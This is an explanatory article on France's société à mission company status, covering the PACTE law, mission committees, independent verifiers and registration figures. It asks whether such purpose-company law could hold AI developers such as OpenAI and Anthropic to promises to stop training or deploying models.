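# France's société à mission, the 2021 removal of Danone's chief executive, and purpose companies as a legal home for AI stop obligations

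## Promises to stop AI development, and the company law they would rest on

A *société à mission* is a French company that has written social or environmental objectives into its constitutional document and accepts regular checks on its progress towards them. France created the status in 2019 through the PACTE law. The food group Danone became the first listed company to adopt it, in June 2020. Nine months later Danone's board, under pressure from investors, removed Emmanuel Faber as chairman and chief executive. Delaware, Italy, Spain, Canada and Britain have rough equivalents. Two of the leading AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, have adopted the Delaware version, and both have promised, at one time or another, to stop work on AI in certain circumstances. No court has yet decided whether any of these company forms could bind a developer to such a promise.

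A stop obligation is a binding duty on an AI developer to halt the training or deployment of a model when a stated condition is met. Its drafters must specify the condition, the activity that has to stop, and who decides whether the condition has been met. Most of the difficulty is in making the duty binding. A company can sincerely announce that it will stop and still be free to change its mind, so it has an obligation only if someone else can hold it to the announcement.

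### Two promises

OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in its 2018 Charter, a short statement of principles. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI commits to stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI says it fears a late race to build AGI with no time for safety precautions. Commentators call the commitment the stop-and-assist clause. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements and gave only one example of a trigger, a better-than-even chance that the other project will succeed within two years. The Charter doesn't specify who would judge whether a rival is value-aligned and how likely it is to succeed, but it implies that OpenAI would.

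The Charter is not a charter in the Delaware legal sense, which is a certificate of incorporation, the document that creates a company and sets its basic rules. The difference came up in October 2025, when OpenAI moved its business into a new Delaware company. The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed the move because a non-profit controlled the business and state attorneys general supervise charities. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), one commitment the Delaware attorney general obtained was that the new company will use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission. In the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI agreed that the company would publish the Charter as the description of those principles. This binds the company only weakly, since it can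 publish a text without obeying every clause in it. In Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), a coalition that had fought OpenAI's original plan welcomed the concession as a fresh commitment to stop and assist. The coalition added that the stop-and-assist clause would legally bind the new company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, and that it is not.

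Six months later OpenAI's chief executive published a new list of principles with no such clause. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects periods in which OpenAI will need to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. He also reserves the right to change the principles and promises to be open about when, how and why they change. In *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, Desmarais (2026) reported the omission for Euronews as the end of OpenAI's promise to step aside. But the Charter, which contains the promise to stop, was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026.

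Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made a promise about its own work in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The policy set capability thresholds and the safeguards each would require. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with only basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. If tests could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, Anthropic would treat the model as having crossed it. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

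In February 2026 Anthropic dropped that pledge. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. The risk to the world depends on what every developer does, so if one pauses while the rest continue, the least careful will determine the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Two narrower promises to delay remain. Anthropic will hold back a highly capable model if it has a clear lead over its competitors and lacks a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only for as long as it believes the lead is significant. It will also hold back if every competitor at that level has strong safety measures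 and its own are weaker. Anthropic itself decides whether either condition is met.

How much Anthropic gave up is debatable. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that a footnote in the old policy contained an escape clause. In 2023 the clause covered only an extreme emergency, but from the second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards whenever another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund had never thought a pause likely, and on balance they prefer candour to a commitment that the company would not keep. They also report a less obvious argument for the change, that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger very costly measures. This is a problem for any stop obligation whose trigger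 is controlled by the company that would have to stop.

The procedure for making the change matters here as much as its merits. Under version 3.0, the chief executive and a designated safety officer propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting a trust that appoints some of the directors. Nobody outside the board can block an amendment. Anthropic (2026) clarified in an April 2026 update that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks fit, but this does not oblige it to pause.

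In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had suspended part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic disclosed that it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. Managers made both decisions, and no outsider had a right to compel either pause.

### Why people look to the constitutional document

OpenAI can rewrite its Charter by itself, and Anthropic can do the same with its policy. *AI Governance*, a 2026 article by the investment fund Variant, argues that a board acting alone can change a mission statement, a values page, a board policy or a side letter, and that only the certificate of incorporation binds it. Amending the certificate takes a shareholder vote. The founders can also give a separate class of shares a veto, and under Delaware law the company cannot remove a class's rights without that class's consent.

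A promise placed there must also be specific, because a court can enforce only what it can compare with facts. Variant therefore recommends terms such as a duty to deploy frontier models only after a named safety evaluation. The fund also warns founders against accepting a right to be consulted where they need a right to block, because a board can consult them and then proceed anyway.

Some legal scholars doubt that any text is enough to enforce such a promise. In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, Gad Weiss argues that formal powers are only part of the control over a start-up, since whoever supplies its money, computing power or expertise can press its guardians to give way. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, makes a similar case from the events of November 2023, when OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Altman. Employees threatened to leave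 en masse for Microsoft, and within days Altman was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were gone. Variant observes that none of this required a change to the formal structure. A promise in a company's constitution therefore needs people who can keep their seats while they enforce it, and that depends on more than drafting.

Five questions bring these points together, and they apply to a purpose company in any country:

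1. Who can change the text? If the directors can do it alone, the promise lasts until it becomes expensive.
2. Who appoints and removes the directors? They will decide whether to stop, with an eye on whoever can dismiss them.
3. Who checks compliance? A developer that monitors its own trigger has a motive to find that nothing has happened yet.
4. Who may go to court? A duty that only its beneficiaries' opponents can enforce is unlikely to see a courtroom.
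5. What can the court order? A halt, the annulment of a decision and an award of damages would have very different effects on a company in the middle of training a model.

### The Delaware baseline

Most American start-ups incorporate in Delaware, where a public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit. Anthropic's charter names the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named benefit. According to the *Harvard Law Review* chapter, courts review that balancing under the business judgment rule, which means judges do not second-guess a decision that directors made with care and without a conflict of interest. A board that discussed halting AI development and decided to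 continue, for stated reasons, would very probably have met its duty.

Lawyers disagree about what the PBC form adds. Variant cites a 2010 case in which the Delaware Court of Chancery struck down a defence that the founders of Craigslist, the classified-advertising site, had adopted against their minority shareholder eBay. The court held that directors of an ordinary company cannot protect a "culture" at the shareholders' expense. Weiss thinks founders overestimate this danger, because directors of ordinary companies may already favour safety if they can plausibly present it as good for shareholders in the long run. On either view, the PBC form allows directors to stop AI development but does not oblige them to.

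Shareholders of a public benefit corporation (PBC) can drop the public benefit by a simple majority unless the charter requires a larger vote, and few charters do. A 2024 study by Jens Dammann, cited by Variant, found that only four of the nineteen PBCs then trading on US markets required a larger vote to weaken the mission, although thirteen of the others protected different parts of their charters that way. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI developers on safety, Elon Musk's xAI had Nevada's equivalent of PBC status from April 2023 and ended it in May 2024. Even a charter that requires a larger vote can leave a gap. In 2024 the Court of Chancery allowed The Trade Desk, an advertising company, to move its incorporation from Delaware to Nevada on a simple majority, because the two-thirds clause in its charter did not mention such a move.

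Shareholders also elect the directors, unless the charter gives that right to a particular class of shares, as OpenAI's does for its non-profit foundation and Anthropic's does for its trust. The company must report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has pursued the benefit, but it may keep the report private, and the law requires no outside review. Studies that Variant cites found that companies report inconsistently and often ignore the duty.

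Access to the courts is narrower still. The public that the mission serves cannot sue. A shareholder can, but only with at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million. The 2025 restructuring valued the OpenAI foundation's 26 per cent holding at about $130 billion, so a 2 per cent stake would be worth about $10 billion. Few people own that much, and those who do would usually gain from the release they would be asking a judge to prevent. A stock-market listing would greatly reduce the stake required but would not change that motive. On Variant's reading of the statute, a successful claimant could obtain an order to change course but no money. For a stop obligation, the order would be the more useful remedy.

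Courts have rarely considered these rules. By Variant's count, shareholders have sued four listed Delaware PBCs, but never over the balancing duty, and no court has held a company to its public-benefit mission. Musk's suit against OpenAI might have tested whether the company's mission binds it, but in May 2026 a jury found that he had brought his claims too late.

### French companies in outline

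French companies have similar parts under different names. A company files its constitutional document, the *statuts* or statutes, in a public register. Shareholders act through general meetings. An ordinary meeting approves the accounts and elects directors, but only an extraordinary one can amend the statutes of a large share company.

The *société anonyme* (SA) is the usual form for large and listed companies, and the Commercial Code fixes most of its internal organisation. In the common version, a board of three to eighteen directors sets the company's strategy and appoints and can dismiss the chief executive. Shareholders elect the directors, apart from any who represent employees, and can remove them at any time without giving a reason. An extraordinary meeting can amend the statutes with two-thirds of the votes cast, not counting abstentions. Shareholders with a quarter of the voting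 shares must take part, or a fifth if the company has to call the meeting a second time. At the minimum turnout for a first meeting, holders of one-sixth of the voting shares could therefore amend the statutes. Holders of just over a third of the votes cast can block any amendment.

The founders of a *société par actions simplifiée* (SAS) can set far more of the company's rules themselves, and French start-ups commonly choose the form for that reason. An SAS must have a president, and its shareholders must take a few decisions together. Otherwise the statutes determine whether there is a board, who appoints and dismisses the managers, and what majority can amend the statutes, up to unanimity. The Code requires unanimity for some clauses, such as one that forbids shareholders to sell their shares for a period. An SAS cannot list its shares on a stock exchange, so a company that wants a listing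 has to convert, usually into an SA, and the two-thirds rule then replaces whatever majority its founders had agreed. A company of either form can register as a société à mission, and registration does not change these majorities.

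## From considering social issues to registering a mission

The PACTE law of 22 May 2019 requires every French company to consider the social and environmental issues its business raises. It also lets any company add a statement of purpose to its statutes, and it created the status of société à mission for companies that do so and accept outside monitoring. An AI developer incorporated in France would therefore have to consider the social and environmental issues its business raises even if it never became a société à mission.

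Orvanne, an invented paint company organised as an SA, helps show the differences. Its best-selling varnish contains a solvent, and a new medical study suggests that the solvent damages the nerves of professional painters. The directors have to decide whether to stop selling the varnish.

### The duty on every company

Article 1833 of the Civil Code has long required a company to have a lawful purpose and serve the common interest of its members. The PACTE law added a second paragraph, which requires managers to run a company in its corporate interest (*intérêt social*), "taking into consideration" the social and environmental issues of its activity. The corporate interest is the interest of the company itself, which can differ from what its current shareholders want. The rule covers every company, including a family company that owns a single block of flats.

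The duty to take social issues into consideration governs how directors reach a decision but leaves the decision to them. Orvanne's directors would breach it if they ignored the medical study altogether, but they would very probably comply if they read it, worked out the cost of a substitute and chose to keep selling the varnish with a warning label. The article sets no level of harm at which a company has to stop. The directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation are in much the same position.

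### A raison d'être in the statutes

Article 1835 of the Civil Code lists what a company's statutes must contain, including its name, capital and object, which is the range of activities it may carry on. Orvanne's object would be making and selling paints and varnishes. The PACTE law added an optional item, the raison d'être, which the article defines as the principles the company adopts and intends to devote resources to in the course of its business. A government guide, Service-Public's *Quality of “mission business”* (2025), gives the example of a textile company whose raison d'être is to offer environmentally friendly fabrics that can replace plastic and disposable products.

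In an SA, the Commercial Code requires the board to take the raison d'être into account, where there is one, when it sets the company's strategy. Suppose Orvanne's shareholders vote to add the words "to make colour that is safe for the people who apply it". The directors would find it harder to defend the varnish, and a shareholder could quote the words at the annual meeting. But the words don't specify a product, a level of exposure or a date. The directors decide how the principle applies, and article 1835 doesn't require anyone outside the company to check. The mention of resources is the most demanding part of the definition, because a company that adopts a principle and never spends anything on it has not done what the article describes.

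Some companies publish a raison d'être on their website without adding it to their statutes. Article 1835 does not cover such a text, and a board can rewrite it as easily as OpenAI can rewrite its Charter.

### The five conditions for registering

Article L. 210-10 of the Commercial Code sets the conditions for the status. In the unofficial English translation by French Business Law, a company that meets them "may publicly state that it is a mission-driven company". There are five:

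1. The statutes must contain a raison d'être, as article 1835 defines it.
2. The statutes must specify one or more social and environmental objectives that the company makes it its mission to pursue in its business. Service-Public's guide adds that the objectives must be precise enough for someone to assess them.
3. The statutes must explain how the company will monitor its mission. They have to provide for a mission committee, separate from the company's existing organs and with at least one employee on it. The committee alone does the monitoring, and it reports every year to the shareholders' meeting that approves the accounts. A company with fewer than 50 employees may appoint a single "mission referent" instead, who can be a member of staff.
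4. An independent outside body must verify whether the company is carrying out its objectives. Its opinion accompanies the committee's report.
5. The company must declare its status to the registrar of the commercial court, who publishes it in the companies register.

Before publishing the declaration, the registrar checks only whether the statutes meet the first three conditions. If they contain a raison d'être, at least one objective and a clause setting up a committee, the registrar has no ground to refuse, even if the committee has no members yet. The registrar cannot check the fourth condition, because a newly registered company has nothing to verify. The first verification is due within eighteen months of publication, or within two years for a company with fewer than 50 employees. Until then, a company can call itself a société à mission based only on the wording of its statutes.

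The law also lets each company choose its own mission, indicators, targets, committee members and verifier, as Carenews' *Sociétés à mission* (2026) explains. According to a study that Carenews reports, the legislature wanted to let a company express what is particular to it instead of fitting it into a universal scoring grid. The drawback is that two companies can hold the same status after promising very different amounts.

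Orvanne's shareholders might adopt the objective of removing from all its products, by the end of 2028, every solvent that regulators classify as toxic to the nerves, or they might adopt the objective of "contributing to the well-being of painters". The registrar would accept either, but only the first would give a verifier something definite to measure. If Orvanne adopted the first and were still selling the varnish in 2029, the verifier should report that it had missed its objective. Orvanne could then lose the right to call itself a société à mission, but Article L. 210-10 would not empower anyone to withdraw the varnish from sale.

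A competitor that had given up such solvents ten years earlier but had written nothing about it in its statutes could not register. Registration depends on what a company has written in its statutes and the monitoring it accepts, not on its past conduct.

### Why the status changes neither votes nor the board

Service-Public describes the société à mission as a "quality" that a company can acquire without changing its legal form, so Orvanne would remain an SA and a start-up would remain an SAS. Mutual insurers and cooperatives can also take part. Some organisations are still excluded. According to Mediatico's *Sociétés à mission* (2026), the Communauté des entreprises à mission, an association that promotes the status, is asking Parliament to open it to state-owned industrial bodies and to certain professional and farming partnerships.

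The article is drafted as a permission to make a public claim, so it changes little else. None of its conditions concerns shares, votes, majorities or the appointment of directors. The mission committee must be separate from the bodies that run the company, and its powers are to carry out checks and obtain documents. Shareholders and directors therefore keep the powers they had before. An investor who buys a tenth of the shares in a société à mission gets the same votes as in any other company of that form.

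The objectives have some legal weight because they are part of the statutes, which directors have to respect. They would have the same weight if a company wrote them into its statutes without registering. Registration adds the committee, the verifier and the right to use the name.

The Observatoire des sociétés à mission's *Portrait des sociétés à mission* (2021), a survey by the body that tracks these companies, argues that writing the mission into the statutes secures the shareholders' commitment and so puts social, environmental and economic performance on the same level. It is partly right about commitment, because in an SA removing the mission takes the same two-thirds vote as adopting it, so a bare majority of shareholders cannot drop it. The law gives less support to the claim of equal ranking. Article L. 210-10 sets no rule for directors when an objective and the share price conflict,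 and the shareholders who will judge their choice also appoint them. Founders who want stronger protection must look elsewhere in company law.

### The problem the reformers wanted to solve

The idea came largely from the management research centre at Mines Paris, an engineering school. From the late 2000s Blanche Segrestin, Armand Hatchuel and, later, Kevin Levillain worked there on the reform of French company law. They began by observing that the law defines the *société*, the legal entity that shareholders create and own shares in, but not the *entreprise*, the joint undertaking in which managers, employees and investors develop new things. In their account, this gap did little harm while managers were free to run companies as they saw fit. From the 1980s managers came under growing pressure to act as the shareholders' agents, and a manager whose project needed ten years could be removed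 by investors who planned to stay for one.

Their remedy was a company with an extended purpose, the *société à objet social étendu*. Its shareholders would vote to write social, environmental or scientific goals into the statutes. The vote would bind people who bought shares later, and managers could cite it to justify spending on those goals. Levillain studied the purpose companies that several American states had begun to allow, and the French proposal borrowed from them. The proposal did not strictly need a new law, since Nutriset, a Normandy company that makes food for malnourished children, wrote an extended purpose into its statutes under existing rules in 2015.

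In January 2018 four ministers asked Nicole Notat and Jean-Dominique Senard to report on business and the general interest. Notat, a former trade union leader, ran the social-ratings agency Vigeo-Eiris, and Senard headed the tyre maker Michelin. They heard from about 200 people in two months. Their report, *L'entreprise, objet d'intérêt collectif*, came out on 9 March 2018, according to CREDA (2018), a business-law research centre in Paris.

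The summary on the government information site Vie publique opens with short-termism and the growing power of finance. According to the summary, today's temporary holder of shares has little in common with the business partner envisaged in the Civil Code of 1804. French law never obliged directors to maximise shareholder value, but the people whom Notat and Senard interviewed said shareholders had seized power since the 1980s. They attributed this to investment funds from English-speaking countries, constant comparison with companies that do have to maximise returns, and bonuses tied to financial results. Activist investors had strengthened the impression since the 2008 crisis.

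If the Civil Code did not cause profit-maximising, it is not obvious why amending the Code would change it. Notat and Senard accepted that no one could blame the text for this behaviour, but asked whether a different text might limit it. They also thought that a change in the law carries symbolic force in a country where statutes matter more than judicial decisions. They expected the raison d'être to guide boards through important decisions and offset short-term financial criteria, though they admitted that some companies would be tempted to use it for marketing. These changes work by persuasion, and neither the new article 1833 nor the raison d'être directly affects shareholders' votes or managers' pay, the sources of the pressures they had identified.

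They recommended a light rule for all companies and options for those that wanted to go further, and the PACTE law kept that design. It did not keep all the details:

- Notat and Senard wanted managers to run a company "in its own interest" (*intérêt propre*), so that no one could equate that interest with the interests of the shareholders. The law uses *intérêt social*, the term French judges already used.
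- They wanted every board to formulate a raison d'être, and only its inclusion in the statutes to be optional. The law makes the whole thing optional.
- They proposed four criteria for an "entreprise à mission": a raison d'être in the statutes, an "impact committee" with resources of its own, measurement by a third party with public reporting, and the non-financial statement that companies with more than 500 employees had to publish. The law drops the non-financial statement. It adds a requirement to write specific objectives into the statutes alongside the raison d'être.

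The last of these changes matters most for a stop obligation, because an objective can be a condition that a company has either met or missed. A raison d'être is a principle, and directors can argue about what it requires.

Schmite, Valiergue and Victoria (2018) went further in *Entreprises engagées*, a report for the Jean-Jaurès Foundation, a think tank close to the Socialist Party. They proposed rewriting article 1833 so that companies would exist in the interest of all the parties that make up the business. The PACTE law instead kept the older paragraph about the common interest of the members and added its new duty beneath it.

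Notat and Senard also had more influence on legislation than most of their predecessors. The Sudreau report of 1975 had already called for more independence for employees and attention to the environment, according to conference proceedings from France Stratégie (2019), a government policy institute. The two Viénot reports on company boards in the 1990s led only to a code of good conduct, but the PACTE bill drew directly on Notat and Senard's 2018 report.

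### What Parliament changed

The government's bill reached the National Assembly in June 2018. It contained the changes to articles 1833 and 1835, and deputies added the société à mission during the debates. In July a special Assembly committee heard from Notat. Its chair, Olivia Grégoire, called the chapter on the role of business the shortest in the bill but politically very strong, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 4* (2018).

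Much of the later argument was about how many formal arrangements the status should require. In September, Dubost and Lescure, two of the deputies in charge of the bill, secured an exemption for companies with fewer than 250 employees (*Amendement n° 2421*, 2018). They argued that the full arrangements would be too heavy a burden for such companies, which could instead replace the special committee with one person, a mission referent. They took the idea from Italy, where each *società benefit*, or purpose company, appoints someone to be responsible for its impact.

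The Senate, the upper house, then removed the separate monitoring body, the rules for checking the mission, and the threshold for the referent (Dubost, 2019, *Amendement n° 1061*). Without them the status would have amounted to little more than a declaration. Dubost's amendment, which the Assembly adopted in March 2019, restored all three on the ground that the status needed adequate supervision. It also lowered the threshold to 50 employees, so companies with 50 to 249 employees, which could have used a referent under the first version, would need a full committee. The deputies kept the Senate's extension of the status to mutual societies and some of its more precise drafting.

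Dubost's amendment of March 2019 was close to the present law. Its main omission was the employee's seat on the mission committee, which Parliament added before finishing the law in May. The amendment also contained the scheme's only sanction, a court order to stop using the title "société à mission". None of these amendments mentions voting rights or the election of directors. The deputies and senators disagreed about how closely outsiders should monitor a company's mission, but both houses left control of the company with its shareholders.

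### How many companies have registered

The Communauté des entreprises à mission runs the Observatoire des sociétés à mission, which publishes a regular count called the barometer. According to *Le premier baromètre des sociétés à mission*, the Communauté found companies through daily monitoring and reports from its members and Mines Paris. It counted a company only after checking that its shareholders had voted the new statutes, so the barometer leaves out companies that have only announced that they intend to become sociétés à mission.

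| Date | Sociétés à mission | Change |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 | 605 | |
| End of 2022 | 1,099 | +494 |
| End of 2023 | 1,585 | +486 |
| End of 2024 | 1,961 | +376 |

These year-end figures come from Boursorama's *Les entreprises à mission sont 2.000, un nombre doublé en deux ans*, which reports the barometer for 2024. By November 2026 there were more than 2,600, according to Mediatico. This rounded press figure may not use the same method, but it suggests that the number has kept rising by roughly 330 a year, more slowly than in 2022 and 2023.

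The companies had just over a million employees between them at the end of 2024. The average was about 510, but very large employers such as La Poste, the postal operator, which adopted the status in 2021, raise it well above the typical size. Small and medium-sized businesses made up 81 per cent, mid-sized companies 13.6 per cent and large companies 5.4 per cent, or a little over 100. Large companies are over-represented, since they account for only 0.57 per cent of all French businesses. More than half of the companies were founded after the PACTE law. The largest sector was telecoms, computing and technology, with 295 companies, ahead of strategy consulting with 263, so the status is familiar in the sector where a French AI developer would start out.

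The status is much rarer among listed companies. The Observatoire counted five in September 2021. The total number of sociétés à mission has more than quadrupled since the end of 2021, so the listed group has probably grown too, but most sociétés à mission are private companies with few owners. *Évolution de l'actionnariat dans les sociétés à mission* (Hollandts, Baudoux and colleagues) studied 102 of them between 2014 and 2021 and found that ownership tended to become more concentrated and more stable after a company adopted the status. The study is exploratory, and the pattern has at least two possible explanations. The status may attract patient shareholders, or owners who already intend to stay may be the ones who choose it. If the second is right, an investor could learn something about the owners from the status, but it would do little to restrain them.

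The totals do not show how many companies have given up the status. A rise of 376 in 2024 could mean that 376 companies joined and none left, or that 450 joined and 74 left or closed down. A count of departures, with the reasons for each, would be better evidence of how well the commitment lasts than the totals are.

In November 2026 the Communauté des entreprises à mission published a study with the accountants KPMG and researchers at Mines Paris, based on about 500 answers to two questionnaires, 40 interviews and an analysis of 500 missions. Mediatico reports that 38 per cent of respondents had given up something because of their mission. For 24 per cent it was a client, and for 15 per cent it was the sale of a product or service. This is the closest French evidence of companies stopping something they could have continued. But the companies chose to answer and described their own conduct,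 and the Communauté exists to promote the status. The survey also does not show how much money was at stake, and turning away one client costs far less than abandoning the main product.

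## The mission committee and the independent verifier

The mission committee and the independent verifier are the two checks on a société à mission. They can see the company's documents but cannot change its decisions.

A company can adopt objectives without accepting these checks. *L'entreprise à mission, un projet collectif* (2021), a study by the trade union CFDT, gives the example of the lottery operator FDJ. It had a raison d'être, social and environmental objectives and a stakeholder committee, but no annual committee report and no verifier, so it could not claim *société à mission* status.

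### Who sits on the committee

Article L. 210-10 of the Commercial Code reserves a committee seat for an employee but has no other rule on who sits on the committee, how many members it has, who chooses them, how long they serve or whether the company pays them. The CFDT raised several of these gaps in 2021 and pointed out that the law doesn't specify which employee should have the seat. Managers could therefore give it to someone they like instead of an elected staff representative.

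Each company fills the gaps itself, and in practice this falls largely to its managers. Arthaud & Associés' *Avis de vérification de l'organisme tiers indépendant* (2026), an opinion on Groupe SOS Consulting, lists setting up the mission committee among management's responsibilities. The members may therefore owe their seats, and any fee, to the people they monitor.

The committee has to be a separate body, but the article doesn't bar directors from joining it. In 2021 Danone's lead director sat on its committee, according to the CFDT. Nicole Notat, who had co-written the 2018 report behind the reform, chaired the committee at the mutual insurer MAIF.

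KPMG's *Panorama des Sociétés à Mission*, a 2023 study of 50 companies, found at least one external member on 96 per cent of mission committees and an external majority on 68 per cent. Because external members don't depend on the company for a salary, they can speak more freely than employees. But the law doesn't protect anyone's seat, so unless the statutes fix a term, managers can replace a member they appointed who proves difficult.

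### What the committee can and cannot do

At Orvanne, the invented paint company with the harmful varnish, the committee could use its right to documents to ask for the medical study, the sales figures and the budget for developing a substitute. Shareholders receive the committee's annual report alongside the management report, but the law doesn't require them to vote on it or the company to publish it. According to *Hors-série : Nouveau rapport sur 5 années de société à mission*, from the newsletter machineasens, the verifier's opinion is the only document a société à mission must publish.

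The committee cannot block a decision, and it cannot appoint or dismiss a director or manager. If Orvanne's directors chose to keep selling the varnish, the committee could criticise them in front of the shareholders but not overrule them.

Founders might want to give the committee a veto in the statutes, but it isn't clear that they can. In French Business Law's translation, Article L. 210-10 makes the committee "exclusively responsible" for monitoring, which suggests that nobody else may do it. The French, *chargé exclusivement de ce suivi*, can also mean that the committee may do nothing else. On that reading, a committee with a veto would no longer be the committee the law describes, and the founders would have to give the veto to a different body.

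Without formal power, a committee has to work by persuasion. *Sociétés à mission. Une étude des comités de mission* (Segrestin, Lévêque and Levillain, 2025) found that members don't act as delegates of employees, customers or other groups, and that they do more than review performance figures. They question whether managers' decisions fit the objectives and press the company to reopen options it had closed off. The study calls this "generative control". At Orvanne, such a committee might ask why the directors had compared the old varnish only with the old varnish plus a warning label, and had never costed a water-based one.

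That could change a decision before the directors take it, but only if they are willing to listen. Segrestin and Levillain helped to devise the model, so their favourable account needs support from researchers with no stake in it. Segrestin and Lévêque have since worked with Françoise Dany of EM Lyon, a business school, on *Dossier "La Société à Mission"* (2026), which presents a collection of research on how companies use the status.

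### The mission referent

A company with fewer than 50 permanent employees can have a mission referent instead of a committee if its statutes provide for it. The law, reprinted in the French Treasury's *Consultation publique sur un projet de décret en Conseil d'État*, allows the referent to be an employee as long as the employment contract is for a real job, not just the title of referent.

The arrangement costs little, but it has an employee assess the employer, so the outside verifier is the only independent check. A young AI company could spend its first years under this lighter rule.

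It is hard to know how many small companies choose a referent. KPMG studied only companies that had published a committee report, so its finding that almost all 50 had a committee, including those small enough to do without one, was nearly guaranteed.

### Choosing the verifier

The economy ministry's decree, *Décret no 2020-1* (2020), set the verifier's basic rules. They are now *Article R210-21 of the French Commercial code*, which French Business Law publishes in French and English.

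A verifier needs accreditation from COFRAC, the French accreditation committee, or another accreditation body that has signed the European mutual-recognition agreement. Because no one held this accreditation when the status was new, the decree let a body with a pending application carry out a company's first check if the accreditor had ruled the application admissible. Verifiers now include accountancy firms such as Arthaud & Associés and inspection companies such as SOCOTEC.

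The company's managing body chooses the verifier, unless the statutes give the choice to someone else. The first term can last up to six financial years, and renewals can extend it to a total of twelve. Shareholders normally appoint a company's statutory auditors, so by default the verifier is closer to management than the auditors are.

Verifiers must follow the conflict-of-interest rules for statutory auditors, which forbid an auditor to hold an interest in the company it audits, so a firm that owned shares in Orvanne could not be its verifier. But a verifier can still want to keep its client, and managers who dislike an opinion can look for another firm when the term ends. Founders who worry about this could use the exception in the article to let the mission committee, the shareholders or an outside body choose the verifier.

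The choice of verifier also affects what the audit examines. ORÉE, an association concerned with companies' environmental practice, recorded practitioners' October 2021 discussion of trial audits in its *Compte-rendu du Groupe de Travail Reporting RSE* (2021). Alain Schnapper, vice-president of the Communauté des entreprises à mission, told the working group that accountants tended to concentrate on indicators, while firms with a consulting background paid more attention to how the company organised itself around its mission. He advised companies to choose their verifier carefully and to negotiate the audit's content and priorities with it.

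### Timetable, access and publication

After the first check, the verifier must return at least every two years. A company with fewer than 50 permanent employees at its latest check can ask for a three-year interval. These intervals are reasonable for a promise to phase out a solvent but long for a promise to halt the training of an AI model, because a developer can train and release a model between two checks.

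The verifier has access to every document the company holds that is useful for its opinion, and it can make site visits. It can also visit other organisations that the objectives concern, such as a supplier, but only if they agree. The Treasury's draft decree did not require their agreement. It also gave companies twelve months for their first check, while the final decree gives most of them eighteen.

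The company has to post the verifier's latest opinion on its website and keep it there for at least five years.

### How a verifier decides that a company has met an objective

The 2020 decree required the verifier to state whether the company was complying with its objectives, but did not specify how to decide. The Ministère de l'Économie, des Finances et de la Relance's *Décret no 2021-669 du 27 mai 2021* (2021) left the method to a ministerial order, which ministers issued the same day. The order now forms two articles of the Commercial Code.

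Article A210-1, on French Business Law's site, lists the verifier's checks. The verifier examines the company's documents and asks the committee or referent how well the company is carrying out its objectives. It also asks the managers what they have done and spent and, where relevant, questions the people an objective concerns. If the company has set operational targets or indicators, the verifier tests samples of the data behind them.

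The second, Article A210-2, governs the judgment. For each objective in the statutes, the verifier assesses four things over the period since the last check:

1. the resources the company used to meet the objective;
2. the results at the end of the period, in figures where possible, measured against the objective and any operational targets or indicators;
3. whether the resources were adequate, given how the business developed over the period;
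4. any circumstances outside the company that affected the outcome.

The verifier then finds, for each objective, that the company complies, that it does not comply, or that no conclusion is possible. The order doesn't weight the four factors or set a pass mark.

Suppose Orvanne has promised to remove all nerve-damaging solvents from its products by the end of 2028, and a verifier visits in mid-2027. If the company has changed six of its ten products, one more than planned by then, and has set aside enough money for the rest, the verifier would very probably find that it complies. If it has instead cut the research budget while sales grew, and changed only one product, the verifier should find that it does not. If it never recorded which products contain the solvents, the verifier might be unable to reach a conclusion. A fire at the only factory making the substitute would count as an outside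 circumstance, and the verifier would have to decide how much of any shortfall it excused.

Practitioners have emphasized effort. Pauline de Saint Front, who co-chaired the ORÉE group and runs a consultancy, said that a company fails an objective when it has not put the necessary means in place. If the verifier cannot reach a conclusion, she said, that points to a faulty system for tracking the objective or to vague actions.

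The Treasury's draft put more weight on results. A company would have failed an objective if its progress since the last check had not kept pace with its business activity. Orvanne would have failed under that rule if it had spent heavily on research without changing any products. Under the 2021 order, the verifier could take the spending into account and might pass the company.

The difference matters for a stop obligation. A developer either stops when the condition is met or carries on, and spending money on safety research doesn't make up for carrying on. A developer that carried on might still argue that a rival's progress was an outside circumstance that prevented it from stopping, and the order doesn't bar the verifier from considering that argument.

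Each verifier follows a written audit programme. SOCOTEC's programme (2025) is based on ISO/IEC 17029, an international standard for verification bodies, and draws on a guide from AFNOR, the French standards body. The standard governs how verifiers work, but each company decides how demanding its objectives are. Verifiers can write their own programmes, and the ORÉE group heard that COFRAC had no real authority to judge whether a programme was suitable. In 2021 COFRAC hoped that a professional association would write one for all verifiers.

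### One opinion, from first step to last

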